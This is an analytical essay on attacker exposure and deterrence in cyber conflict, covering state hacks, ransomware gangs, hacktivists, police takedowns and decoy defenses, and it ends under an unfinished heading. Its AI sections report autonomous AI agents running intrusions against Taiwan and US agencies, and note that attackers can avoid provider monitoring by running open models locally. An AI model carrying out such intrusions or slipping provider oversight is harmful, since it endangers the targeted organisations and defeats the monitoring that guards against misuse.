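On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. They had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, and altered Safe's web page so that Bybit's managers saw a routine payment while signing away control of the account. They removed the altered code within minutes of the theft. Five days later, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea.

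Naming the thieves did little to help Bybit recover its money. Anyone can watch a cryptocurrency move on its public ledger, so the thieves raced to split and convert the money before exchanges could freeze it. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that companies had frozen about 4% of the money and that more than a quarter had become untraceable.

North Korea is already under heavy sanctions and has little trade or goodwill to lose, so it has little reason to avoid being blamed for an attack. Before the Bybit theft, its hackers were still as careful as any spy, because a single suspicious employee could have stopped them. An alarm on February 20 would have saved more than a billion dollars, but identifying the hackers on February 26 couldn't undo the transfer.

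### The Exchange campaign

The same operation can also begin quietly and become conspicuous later. In early January 2021, hackers started using zero-days in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, against a few chosen victims. Microsoft blamed a Chinese group it calls Hafnium, and in July the US government and its allies blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

The attacks began with quiet access to a few mailboxes. In the last days of February, shortly before Microsoft released its patch on March 2, they became an obvious emergency as intruders began breaking into thousands of servers. On many servers they left a web shell, a small program that lets anyone who can reach it control the machine. The journalist Brian Krebs reported at least 30,000 victims in the United States alone.

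Axelrod and Iliev's threshold would predict this for an exploit that was about to stop working, provided the hackers knew a patch was coming. Microsoft had sent details of the flaws to security partners on February 23 and investigated whether some of that information had leaked.

But the hackers who were careful in January may have stayed careful while less careful groups began using the same exploit. The security company ESET counted at least ten groups exploiting the flaws, several of them before the patch came out. The difference hardly matters to a company that runs an email server, because the days around a patch's release are dangerous either way.

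### Borrowed names and forged clues

States that want an attack noticed but don't want the blame often invent a persona to claim it. Iran's services have done this repeatedly. Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group, but security researchers link it to Iran's intelligence ministry. DomainTools (2026), a company that studies internet domains, describes a newer persona called MrHex that grew from a small market for stolen data into an operation that breaks into networks and leaks what it finds. The company judges that MrHex is aligned with Iran and cooperates with Handala. MrHex has offered credible evidence of breaking into at least one industrial control system, though DomainTools says this could be disinformation. MrHex's websites were down on October 20, 2026.

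Russia's recent personas have done more than leak information. In January 2024 a group called CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn posted video of people tampering with the controls of water systems in Texas, and a tank in the town of Muleshoe overflowed. Mandiant connected the persona to the GRU that April. In December 2025 US prosecutors said that the GRU had founded, funded and directed it. Some of its followers may have been sincere volunteers, and a state can use such people without telling them who they work for.

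Hackers who operate under a persona lose almost nothing by abandoning it. They can drop the name and open a new channel the same afternoon, whereas the SolarWinds operation took years of work. But like extortionists, they need people to believe them, which tempts them to exaggerate. A victim who announces that a persona has caused serious damage may be helping to publicize it.

In a false flag operation, the sponsor frames an existing person or group. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, a program now known as Olympic Destroyer wiped computers that ran the games' network. The program contained a block of data, recording the tools used to build it, that matched software from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky's researchers then noticed that the block didn't fit the rest of the file because somebody had copied it in.

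About two weeks after the ceremony, US officials anonymously told the *Washington Post* that the GRU was responsible. The United States didn't charge GRU officers until October 2020. The forgery misled some outside analysts for a while, but it doesn't seem to have fooled American intelligence for long. A false flag protects its sponsor only until somebody checks it against other evidence, but that may be long enough if the victim tends to act within days.

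### What is deniability good for?

Russia denied the Olympic attack, as it denies the others, but few Western officials believe its denials. Cormac and Aldrich, in *Grey Is the New Black* (2018), call this "implausible deniability" and argue that it can be useful. Covert action was often an open secret even during the Cold War. When a government is widely suspected of an operation but doesn't admit it, rivals see what it can do but may feel less pressure to retaliate.

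It's hard to tell from outside whether a government wanted people to guess that it was responsible. A government that meant to be suspected will issue the same denial as one that was caught by surprise. Historians also know most about the operations that came to light, so the comparison leaves out those that stayed secret. And a sponsor that wanted recognition would be unlikely to forge clues pointing to North Korea.

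Poznansky and Perkoski's *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2018) predicts that states will claim credit for attacks mainly when they want to coerce an opponent, and that they will do so privately, because a victim can't give in to a demand without knowing whose it is. It expects non-state political groups to claim credit publicly, to show their abilities and win recruits. This fits much of the record, since spies and saboteurs gain nothing by claiming credit. But private claims leave no public trace, so the prediction about states is difficult to test. States also blur the distinction between themselves and political groups when they publicize attacks through hacktivist personas. The Sony Pictures hack also fits poorly, because the hackers tried to stop the release of a film without ever admitting that they worked for North Korea, whose leader the film mocked.

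Many states use proxies, such as contractors, to hide their role in attacks. Canfil's *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022) argues that this may no longer be worthwhile. As investigators get better at tracing attacks to sponsors, proxies offer less deniability. Sponsors also give up some control, and a contractor's files can expose its clients. In February 2024, somebody leaked internal files of the Chinese hacking contractor I-Soon, including records of its dealings with police and intelligence agencies.

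States keep hiring contractors anyway. They may have other reasons, such as needing more skilled people than government salaries attract. In that case, poor deniability wouldn't deter them. Deniability also has more than one audience, so a proxy who doesn't fool the NSA may still leave enough doubt to keep a cautious ally from joining sanctions.

Blagden (2020) argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that victims worry too much about identifying their attacker. Coercion means harming someone to change their behavior, so a coercer has to reveal what change he wants. That demand reveals an interest, which the victim can threaten without knowing exactly who holds it. If Russia suffered an attack that served NATO's purposes, it could retaliate against something all the members value and be sure of hurting the culprit, whichever member it was.

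Sony's case suggests a mild version of this policy. The attackers wanted to keep the film from the public, so Sony frustrated them by releasing it, whoever they were. Harsher versions have problems that Blagden himself raises. Retaliating against a shared interest can hurt innocent states and civilians, and it may escalate the conflict. It would also reward false flags. A country that wanted Russia and NATO to fight could attack Russia in a way that appeared to serve NATO, and Russia would retaliate without finding out who attacked it.

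The argument also covers only part of what state hackers do. Blagden notes that espionage and theft don't work by threats, though he counts spying as coercion when a state later uses the information to coerce. The Bybit thieves showed that they wanted money, but this gave the victim nothing specific to threaten.

### Does AI make exposure cheaper?

If AI can write exploits and run intrusions, intelligence services may have less to lose from being caught. Evidence from 2026 tentatively supports this, though investigators know more about what happened than about who did it.

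The best-documented case is in Taiwan, where overseas hackers used AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of steps by themselves, against government agencies in July. The digital ministry confirmed this, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). It said the affected agencies had "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

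The Israeli security company Dream found an archive of about 1,400 files from the attackers' workspace. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) summarizes the contents. Up to eight AI agents worked at once, in 12 waves over roughly four days in early July. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The ministry issued its first advisories on July 20.

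China is only a suspect. According to TechRadar, Dream did not name a group or confirm which government was the target. The attackers' internal notes were in simplified Chinese, which is used on the mainland, but language is one of the easier clues to fake. Lee adds that Dream couldn't determine which AI model the attackers used.

Even less is public about the intrusions in Washington. On December 4, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for breaking into several US government systems (quoted in Political Wire, *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies*, 2026). The systems included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. US officials told the newspaper that the hackers had used an AI tool called Artex, which can attack many organizations in quick succession. Reuters could not confirm the account (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in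 CIA, FBI breaches*, The Jerusalem Post). The FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond, and Beijing generally denies such accusations (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Google also described an AI hacking tool used in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector (DiMolfetta, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, 2026).

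The Taiwan operation put few expensive tools at risk. Its agents ran on Hermes and OpenClaw, two freely available open-source programs, and exploited familiar mistakes such as predictable passwords and test features left switched on. Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted by SecureWorld, stresses that the agents needed no novel exploits. AI seems to be extending what a service can do with the ordinary tools that Buchanan described, which it does not mind losing. The attackers did lose something, though, because Dream now has their whole method. Building a system that worked this well took careful human adjustment, according to the Dream findings in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

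AI could also give hackers less reason to save their zero-days. If it shortens the 22 days that developers once needed to build an exploit, hackers could replace an exposed zero-day sooner. If defenders use AI to find flaws faster, each zero-day will stay useful for less time, so hackers will lose less by exposing it.

For the imaginary spy service in the earlier table, suppose AI halved the replacement cost of the tools and access it could lose if discovered, from 60 to 30. Its payoff would rise from 8 to 20, and it would attack at any chance of discovery below 80%, up from 50%. Halving the chance that the attack was attributed to it would raise the payoff only to 12. But AI can't replace an agent or a decade of access. If those made up 40 of the 60, halving the cost of the rest would also raise the payoff only to 12.

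Whether AI makes operators harder to trace depends partly on whose model they use. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic reported stopping an espionage campaign that used its own model, according to CyberScoop. A company that runs a model for its customers can see what they ask it to do. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind those models don't report criminal use. He cites the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their volume of attacks after turning to DeepSeek and other open models. His article is an opinion piece, and a rise in volume doesn't show that anyone has become harder to identify. Still, open models could plausibly make hackers harder to trace, because no outside company can monitor a model that hackers download and run on their own machines.

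Common tools also remove some of the personal habits investigators rely on, because two services using the same agents may leave similar traces. But AI agents can leave far more records than a human hacker would. The Taiwan archive contained status reports, estimates of which attacks would succeed, and findings the system had considered and rejected. Investigators could reconstruct the intrusion in unusual detail but still did not know who had ordered it.

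## Why do criminals and hacktivists accept exposure, and what deters them?

North Korea's hackers could take Bybit's money without contacting anyone at the company. Most criminals who break into companies have to contact the victim, because what they take is worth far more to the victim than to any buyer. For example, a hospital's patient records are useless to everyone once a criminal has encrypted them, but the hospital may pay millions of dollars to read them again, so the criminal has to tell the hospital what he has done in order to get paid.

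A ransomware crew therefore needs secrecy only for the first part of an attack. It hides while it copies files and looks for backups to destroy, because a victim who noticed the attack then might still stop it. Then it encrypts the victim's machines and leaves a note with the address of a chat page for negotiating. If the victim won't pay, the crew names it on a leak site, a public page where the crew threatens to publish the stolen files.

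By then the crew has revealed the attack and usually its brand, since gangs sign their notes, but not who its members are. Most criminals and hacktivists likewise want people to know about the attack and the alias behind it, but try to keep that alias from being linked to a real name.

### Why a ransomware gang needs a good name

A ransomware gang promises a victim who pays that its key will unlock the files and that it will delete its copy. Suppose a company would lose $5 million without its files and cares only about its average loss. It should pay up to $4.5 million if it thinks the key has a 90% chance of working, but only up to $2.5 million if it thinks the chance is 50%. A reputation for handing over working keys is therefore worth up to $2 million to the gang in a single negotiation.

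A ransomware gang can keep a reputation for honoring its promises while breaking them for years, because victims rarely tell each other what happened. LockBit was the largest such gang in 2023. After Britain's National Crime Agency took over its systems in February 2024, investigators found that it did not routinely delete stolen data when victims paid, and that some of its decryption keys had failed, according to the agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. In 2025 somebody broke into LockBit again and leaked its internal database. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of the leak, found more victims who had paid and still could not recover their files.

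A gang also needs the trust of other criminals. According to the security company Trend Micro, LockBit rented its software to affiliates, freelance hackers who carried out the attacks, and kept 20% of each ransom. Affiliates paid thousands to join, relied on the gang to keep them anonymous, and couldn't sue if it cheated them. In March 2024 another gang, ALPHV, shut down after an affiliate accused it of keeping all of a $22 million ransom from Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies.

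The earlier payoff table showed the ransomware crew with almost nothing to lose by being exposed. That was fair for the crew's tools, but the table left out its brand. Announcing an attack doesn't harm a gang's brand and may even advertise it. But police can do the brand a lot of harm by infiltrating the gang and showing its customers how it treats them.

### Why hacktivists sign their work

Credit matters even more to people who attack for a cause or for fun. Some specialize in defacement, replacing a website's front page with their own message, and submit the results to online archives that serve as a hall of fame. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, point out that this gives defacers good reason to keep one alias, because they would lose the fame attached to a name they discarded.

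They also read the messages left on 5,899 Russian and Ukrainian websites defaced in the first half of 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. About 46% of the defacements were for amusement or reputation, and fewer than 7% took a side in the war. Many of these "hacktivists" seem to have wanted only to get noticed.

Groups with a political purpose need an audience too. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group, organizes volunteers to flood European websites with traffic. A statement by Europol, the EU's police agency, that Europarabct republished describes the volunteers as motivated by "ideology and rewards". US prosecutors said in December 2025 that the group published a daily ranking of its most active volunteers and paid the top ones in cryptocurrency. (They also said that an organization set up by the Kremlin ran the group.)

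LockBit's leader, famous under the alias LockBitSupp, offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity, partly as a boast. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia identified him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

### What makes the risk bearable

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so an indictment in New Jersey can't do much to a Russian who stays in Russia. Gangs seem to leave Russians alone in exchange for this protection. *Inside LockBit* concludes from how the gang handled Russian victims that the gang did not want to interfere with them. Some gangs design their software to check a computer's language settings and stop if it finds Russian.

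Russia's protection of its hackers depends on politics. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at Washington's request. A month later Russia invaded Ukraine, and such cooperation largely ended. The protection also stops at Russia's border. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* reports that in 2024, at the request of French authorities, police arrested a suspected LockBit developer while he was on vacation. Being named therefore limits where a Russian hacker can safely travel, but that may not matter much to one who has no wish to leave the country.

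Criminals can also change names. *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (Palmer, 2026) describes an industry that is growing and splitting into smaller groups, with more than one new gang appearing each week. Some of these gangs are probably old crews under new names. A crew can rename itself for free and escape a bad reputation, but it also gives up a good one, which in the example above could cost it $2 million a victim. Crews whose names were worth little therefore lose the least by rebranding.

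Other offenders hardly think about being caught. Booters are websites that knock other websites or home internet connections offline for a fee, often $10 to $20 a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to throw an opponent out of a video game. In a 2014 study, the people running booters were unconcerned about the police. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) recorded visits to dozens of booters that police had seized. Only 2.3% of the visits came through public proxies or VPNs, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through Tor, a network built for anonymity. Many customers wrongly believed that booters were legal, so they hadn't knowingly accepted the risk of being caught.

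Young attackers also risk less punishment if caught. British police believe most booter customers are minors and have preferred to warn them rather than prosecute. Courts have also been lenient with some far more serious offenders. In 2018 a court sentenced three men aged 21 and 22 to probation and community service for creating and using Mirai, a network of hijacked devices whose code others used to take Twitter and Netflix offline for many users. The sentences were light largely because the men had helped investigators.

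### Hackers within reach of the police

Lapsus$, a loose group made up mostly of teenagers, had no safe haven. It stole data from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft in early 2022. It let subscribers to its public Telegram channel vote on whose data to leak next, and advertised there for employees who would sell access to their companies. Police arrested one of its leading members, Arion Kurtaj, who lived in Oxford, then released him on bail and put him in a hotel without his laptop. There he used a phone and a TV streaming device to break into the game company Rockstar, and he leaked clips of an unfinished Grand Theft Auto game.

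Arrest didn't deter Kurtaj, but his case is weak evidence of how other offenders weigh the risk. Doctors found him unfit to stand trial, and in December 2023 a judge sent him to a secure hospital with no release date.

Scattered Spider is a better test. It is a network of mostly young English speakers who phone company help desks and pose as employees locked out of their accounts. Some members worked as ALPHV affiliates when they attacked the casino company MGM in 2023. ALPHV's Russian-speaking operators supplied the software from a safe distance, while young people in Britain and the United States took most of the risk of arrest.

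In August 2024, Scattered Spider members Thalha Jubair, now 20, and Owen Flowers, now 18, broke into Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. They accessed the names and contact details of about seven million customers, and the attack cost around £25 million, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *To briter dømt for ett av Storbritannias største datainnbrudd noensinne*. All 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person. Jubair and Flowers pleaded guilty on the first day of their trial in June 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*).

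The pair also broadcast the attack live, according to the BBC's Joe Tidy (2026). A thief who cared only about money would have no reason to do that. The judge gave each of them five and a half years and attributed the crime mainly to "selfish bravado" (Poireault, 2026, *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed*).

Money was also a motive, at least in the American case against Jubair. Prosecutors in New Jersey allege that he and others carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million. If the dates are right, the group kept going while police arrested suspected members, including some in the United States, Spain and Britain before the London attack.

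Penalties have since become much heavier. In August 2025 an American judge sentenced Noah Urban, a 20-year-old member from Florida, to ten years in prison. In July, British police had arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. Mandiant saw no new intrusions by the group for some weeks after those arrests. The arrests may have frightened the remaining members, or the police may have caught the people who carried out most of the attacks.

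Either way, the lull in the wider scene didn't last. That August a channel called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters appeared on Telegram, combining the names of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters. Its members announced their retirement in September and were extorting companies again within weeks. Activity also resumed after the ShinyHunters arrests of September 2026, with a new leak site up by late November.

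### What DarkSide tried to avoid

Even criminals with a safe haven can attract more attention than they want. In May 2021 an affiliate of the ransomware gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, while drivers lined up at gas stations.

DarkSide had always wanted its victims to know about its attacks, but this one also drew in the White House. Three days after the pipeline shutdown, the gang announced that it wanted to make money, not create problems for society, and promised to check its affiliates' targets in future. Within days it told affiliates that it had lost its servers and was closing under American pressure. Some researchers suspected that it was disappearing with its affiliates' money. In June the Justice Department recovered most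 of the bitcoin that Colonial had paid.

In response, two large Russian-language crime forums banned advertisements for ransomware. In July a gang called BlackMatter appeared, using software much like DarkSide's. It published a list of targets it said it would not attack, including hospitals and oil and gas companies. That looks like deterrence, though only from attacking certain targets. The restraint was also partly for show, because BlackMatter's affiliates soon attacked American farm cooperatives. The gang closed in November 2021, again citing pressure from the authorities.

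ALPHV, which investigators link to both gangs, had similar rules until the FBI seized its sites in December 2023. Its administrator then told affiliates they could attack hospitals, and US agencies later reported that health care had become its most common target. The attack on Change Healthcare came in February 2024. Gangs avoid hospitals because they expect harsher treatment if they attack them, so ALPHV had less reason to hold back once the FBI had already acted against it.

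### Telling fear from inconvenience

Police action can reduce attacks through deterrence or disruption. Deterrence works on people who could still attack but decide that it isn't worth the likely punishment. Disruption takes away something attackers need, such as a server or a partner who is now in prison. They may then switch to another supplier, name or target, which is called displacement. A fall in the number of attacks doesn't by itself show whether attackers were deterred or disrupted.

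Booters provide some of the best evidence, because there are enough attacks to count. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured attacks with decoy computers that pose as the badly configured machines that booters bounce their traffic off. They modeled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and for the seasons, since attacks rise in school holidays. Then they looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level and matched them to events, five of which stood out.

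| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over Mirai, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

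The Mirai figure is the largest, but Collier and colleagues give it little weight because other events were disturbing the market at the time. They conclude that court cases have no consistent effect, and the vDOS case supports this. After a British court gave a 19-year-old a suspended sentence, attacks on Russian targets fell by 37%, while attacks on American targets barely changed. If fear of a British court were the cause, one would expect attacks on American targets to fall more than attacks on Russian ones, assuming that most booter customers attack people in their own country.

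The takedowns look more like disruption than deterrence. Several smaller booters vanished along with Webstresser, probably because they had been reselling its attacks. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third took about 60% of the market. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% after Dutch police led the Webstresser operation, presumably in revenge.

The longest effect, 13 weeks, followed the closure of a sales channel. HackForums, a large hacking forum where booters advertised, shut its section for those ads after an FBI agent phoned the owner. He ran a public business that he could lose, so a phone call persuaded him, although years of threats had not deterred the advertisers. During the same 13 weeks, in December 2016, police in an international operation arrested 34 people, mostly young booter customers, so the closure may not account for the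 whole effect.

Looking for dips in attacks first and explanations afterwards can also turn up coincidences, because a long list of arrests and court cases is likely to include one near any dip. Differences between countries provide a little evidence against coincidence. The number of attacks in France, which had its own French-language booters, hardly changed after the FBI's operation.

### A few thousand pounds of advertising

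From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that booter attacks were illegal. Attacks had been growing during 2017, with a trend-line slope of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. While the advertisements ran, the slope rose to 6.8 in the United States but flattened to −0.1 in Britain. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

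The comparison with the United States makes this stronger evidence than the dips, because a worldwide event such as the Webstresser takedown should have affected both countries. But Britain is a single case, and police arrested alleged Webstresser administrators there but not in the United States. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe later had mixed results, and British attacks began growing again a few months after the advertisements stopped.

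Collier and colleagues doubt that the campaign worked by "classical" deterrence, in which offenders recalculate their risks. They think it undermined a common belief among booter customers that booting was harmless and practically legal. Attack counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because they fall equally whether a teenager who reads that booting is a crime becomes afraid of the police or just doesn't want to be a criminal. The distinction matters for other offenders. LockBit's affiliates already knew that extortion was illegal, so they would have learned nothing new from an advertisement.

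### Fifty websites seized at once

In December 2022 police carried out a much larger operation against booters. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, and police arrested seven people in the United States and Britain. The NCA also set up fake booters that collected customers' registrations and then displayed a warning. In May 2023 police seized another 13 domains.

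Vu and colleagues, some of whom had tested and ranked the booters for the police, tracked what happened after the seizures. More than half of the booters seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. All 11 from the second wave came back, typically within two days. Customers were slower to return, and the new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones.

Attacks worldwide nevertheless fell by only 20% to 40%, and for no more than about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so even the 20% to 40% drop may be an overestimate. Visits to the seized booters and their replacements stayed low while attacks recovered, so customers presumably found other suppliers or ways to attack. Two booters that claimed over half of all attacks survived both waves.

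There were also some signs of fear. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned. One operator wrote the next day that his income was risky and that more police action was coming, and another offered his source code for sale. People on HackForums talked more about arrest than they had five years earlier, when they mostly mocked the British police. Posts like these can show deterrence in a way that attack counts can't, but there are only a few of them. The operators who gave up were probably the least committed, and a few had quit weeks before the seizures.

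### LockBit loses its customers

The National Crime Agency's campaign against LockBit, Operation Cronos, aimed to undermine trust in the gang. In February 2024, police took over LockBit's leak site and the page where its affiliates managed their attacks. The agency obtained LockBit's source code and information on 194 affiliates. When affiliates next tried to log in, they found a personal message from the police, according to TechTarget. The police also published their findings on the leak site, copying the countdowns the gang had used to threaten victims.

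Affiliates learned that the gang had not kept them anonymous and that few of them made money. Of the 194, as many as 114 appear never to have received a ransom, despite paying to join. Those poor returns may have put off newcomers as much as the threat of prison did.

LockBit was back online within a week, though some of the victims it listed were old ones presented as new. But by May the NCA counted only 69 active affiliates, and monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told Duo that nobody could have closed the gang for good without Russia's cooperation, and he called the operation the next best thing.

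Those figures come from the NCA, which ran the operation, and cover less than three months. They also count only LockBit, so they would be the same whether an affiliate who left had retired from fear or joined a rival group.

Later evidence suggests that the damage to LockBit's brand lasted. The gang still exists, although SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes it as "dismantled". RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, which tracks the gang's current version, listed 18 new posts about victims in the 30 days to late August 2026. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports almost 3,000 attacks across the industry from July to September, or roughly 1,000 a month. On that rough comparison, LockBit's share is about 2%, down from around a quarter in 2023.

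Two other gangs, Qilin and The Gentlemen, now lead the market. This is consistent with affiliates moving to them from LockBit, though nobody outside the gangs can say how many did. Cronos may still have made extortion less profitable by forcing affiliates to start again under weaker brands. Attack counts wouldn't show this because they don't record how much victims paid.

### Volunteers who got bored

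Operation Eastwood, in July 2025, targeted people who mostly didn't carry out attacks for a living. Police from a dozen or more countries disrupted over 100 servers used by NoName057(16). They made two arrests, searched 24 homes and questioned 13 people, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Pro-Russian Cybercrime Network Demolished in Operation Eastwood* reports. The main suspects live in Russia, where these police can't arrest them.

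The group was claiming new attacks before the end of the month, and Britain's cybersecurity agency was still warning organizations about it in January 2026, so the word "demolished" was premature. CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime* more cautiously calls the operation highly disruptive, "at least temporarily". Servers are easy to replace for a group whose leaders are safe and whose volunteers supply much of the attacking power from their own computers.

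The police also warned the volunteers, telling more than 1,000 supporters through a messaging app that they could be legally liable, according to Computing's *Europol cripples pro-Russia cybercrime network*. After that message, a volunteer in Spain or Germany could no longer assume he was anonymous, but one in Moscow may have been proud to receive it.

Volunteers often stop without police intervention. In their study of the Ukraine war, Vu and colleagues found that Russian sites' share of recorded defacements jumped from 0.6% to 14.5% on the day of the invasion. One person carried out 178 of that day's 209 attacks on Russian sites. Defacements returned to their usual level after about two weeks, and traffic floods declined sharply after about a month. The IT Army of Ukraine, a channel the Ukrainian government promoted to organize volunteers, kept posting new targets, but its subscribers reacted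 to them less and less.

To find out why, the researchers interviewed two defacers who had attacked Russian or Ukrainian websites. "I join fast and leave fast," one said. They had run out of easy targets and lost interest. One complained that people who helped the IT Army got no credit. One also became afraid of arrest after the press covered the attacks, and stopped when others did. Two interviews can't show how common that fear was, and the study didn't cover the more committed hackers who steal and leak documents.

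It is hard to show that police deterred hacktivists, because many would have become bored and quit within weeks anyway. NoName057(16) partly counters boredom with rankings and payments, which give volunteers a reason to come back the next day. Measuring the effect of the July 2025 warnings would require comparing volunteers who received one with similar volunteers who didn't. The police may have the records to do this, but the operation's published results give only the number of warnings sent.

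## Which technical defenses depend on the attacker's fear of detection?

A company can defend its network by making break-ins harder, interrupting those in progress, or improving its chances of discovering them later. A spy who fears detection has reason to worry about all three defenses, but a ransomware crew can mostly ignore the last.

### Barriers, interruptions and late discoveries

Barriers make an attack less likely to succeed or more expensive to try. Examples are repaired software, physical login keys, limits on how much data can leave a network, and networks divided so that breaking into a front-desk computer doesn't give access to payroll. Barriers work whether or not the attacker fears detection, and sometimes work better on one who does. Suppose a barrier doubled the cost of attacking for everyone in the earlier payoff table. The ransomware crew's payoff would fall from 6 to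 4 and the hacktivist's from 2 to 1, so both would still attack. The spy service's would fall from 8 to −2, partly because the risk of discovery had already used up most of its margin.

In live monitoring, a person or program notices the intruder and cuts him off. Like the timely alarms described earlier, it works even against attackers who don't fear detection, but only if the response is immediate.

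Other measures mainly raise the chance of discovery afterwards. Companies keep logs of who connected to what, and they employ analysts called threat hunters to search for intruders who triggered no alarm. They also share signatures, which are descriptions that help others recognize an attacker's programs and servers.

The same product can do several of these jobs. A log serves as live monitoring if someone acts on it within minutes. A signature comes too late to protect the company where the tool was found, but it can act as a barrier at the next company by blocking the same tool. The signature hurts a spy service that used one expensive tool on ten victims much more than a crew that can repackage its software within days. A rough test of whether a defense depends on fear of detection is to ask how much it would still protect against an attacker who knows about it and doesn't mind being discovered.

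### Decoys and hired testers

It is harder to tell whether decoys depend on the attacker's fear of detection. A decoy is a fake computer, file or account that no legitimate user has reason to touch. It might waste an intruder's time, set off an alarm, or make him afraid to touch anything else. The Tularosa study tried to separate the effect of decoys from the effect of knowing about them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the study's results for 123 professional testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and report the weak points.

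Each tester spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network with 50 real computers. For about half of the testers, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans much as real machines do but resisted every attack. They also told about half of all testers that the network might contain deception, whether or not it had decoys. The researchers measured progress partly by the use of EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, and had deliberately left several machines vulnerable to it.

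| Group | Testers | Successful exploits reported (average) | EternalBlue alerts on real machines (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

More than half of the commands that named a particular machine included a decoy's address, and testers reported significantly fewer successes when decoys were present.

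The testers who got a false warning are the best test of suspicion by itself. They reported fewer successes than the control group, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the warning alone. These testers also used EternalBlue about as often as the control group. However, some blamed their failures on decoys that weren't there, and one complained that the network "was filled with deception".

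When there were decoys, the warning had mixed effects on how cautiously testers behaved. Warned testers touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers, apparently because they were looking for the trick. But only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned testers. The researchers also saw some testers slow down and others become less cautious, perhaps out of frustration.

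Major, Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data*, point out that warned testers facing decoys made less use of a stolen administrator account, and suggest that attackers "may alter or dampen" an attack when they expect deception. The warned testers may have been cautious, or they may have used the account less because fewer of them broke into a real machine, which testers typically did before trying the account.

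The most important result for defenders doesn't depend on the attacker's fear of detection. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. Nobody was watching the alarms in the experiment, but a security team watching them could have cut off every one of those testers.

Decoys can also obstruct attackers who have nothing to lose, because checking whether something is real still takes effort. In *The Moonraker Study*, an experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, deception placed on the computers themselves kept participants from completing a data theft. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes decoy flaws that defenders plant in software code to mislead AI agents searching for real ones. Even an agent told that there might be decoys confirmed 37.2% fewer real flaws when the code contained them, and it spent about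 30% of its output on the decoys. The warning also made the agent find fewer flaws in code without decoys, presumably because it treated real flaws with suspicion.

### Baiting people who hate to lose

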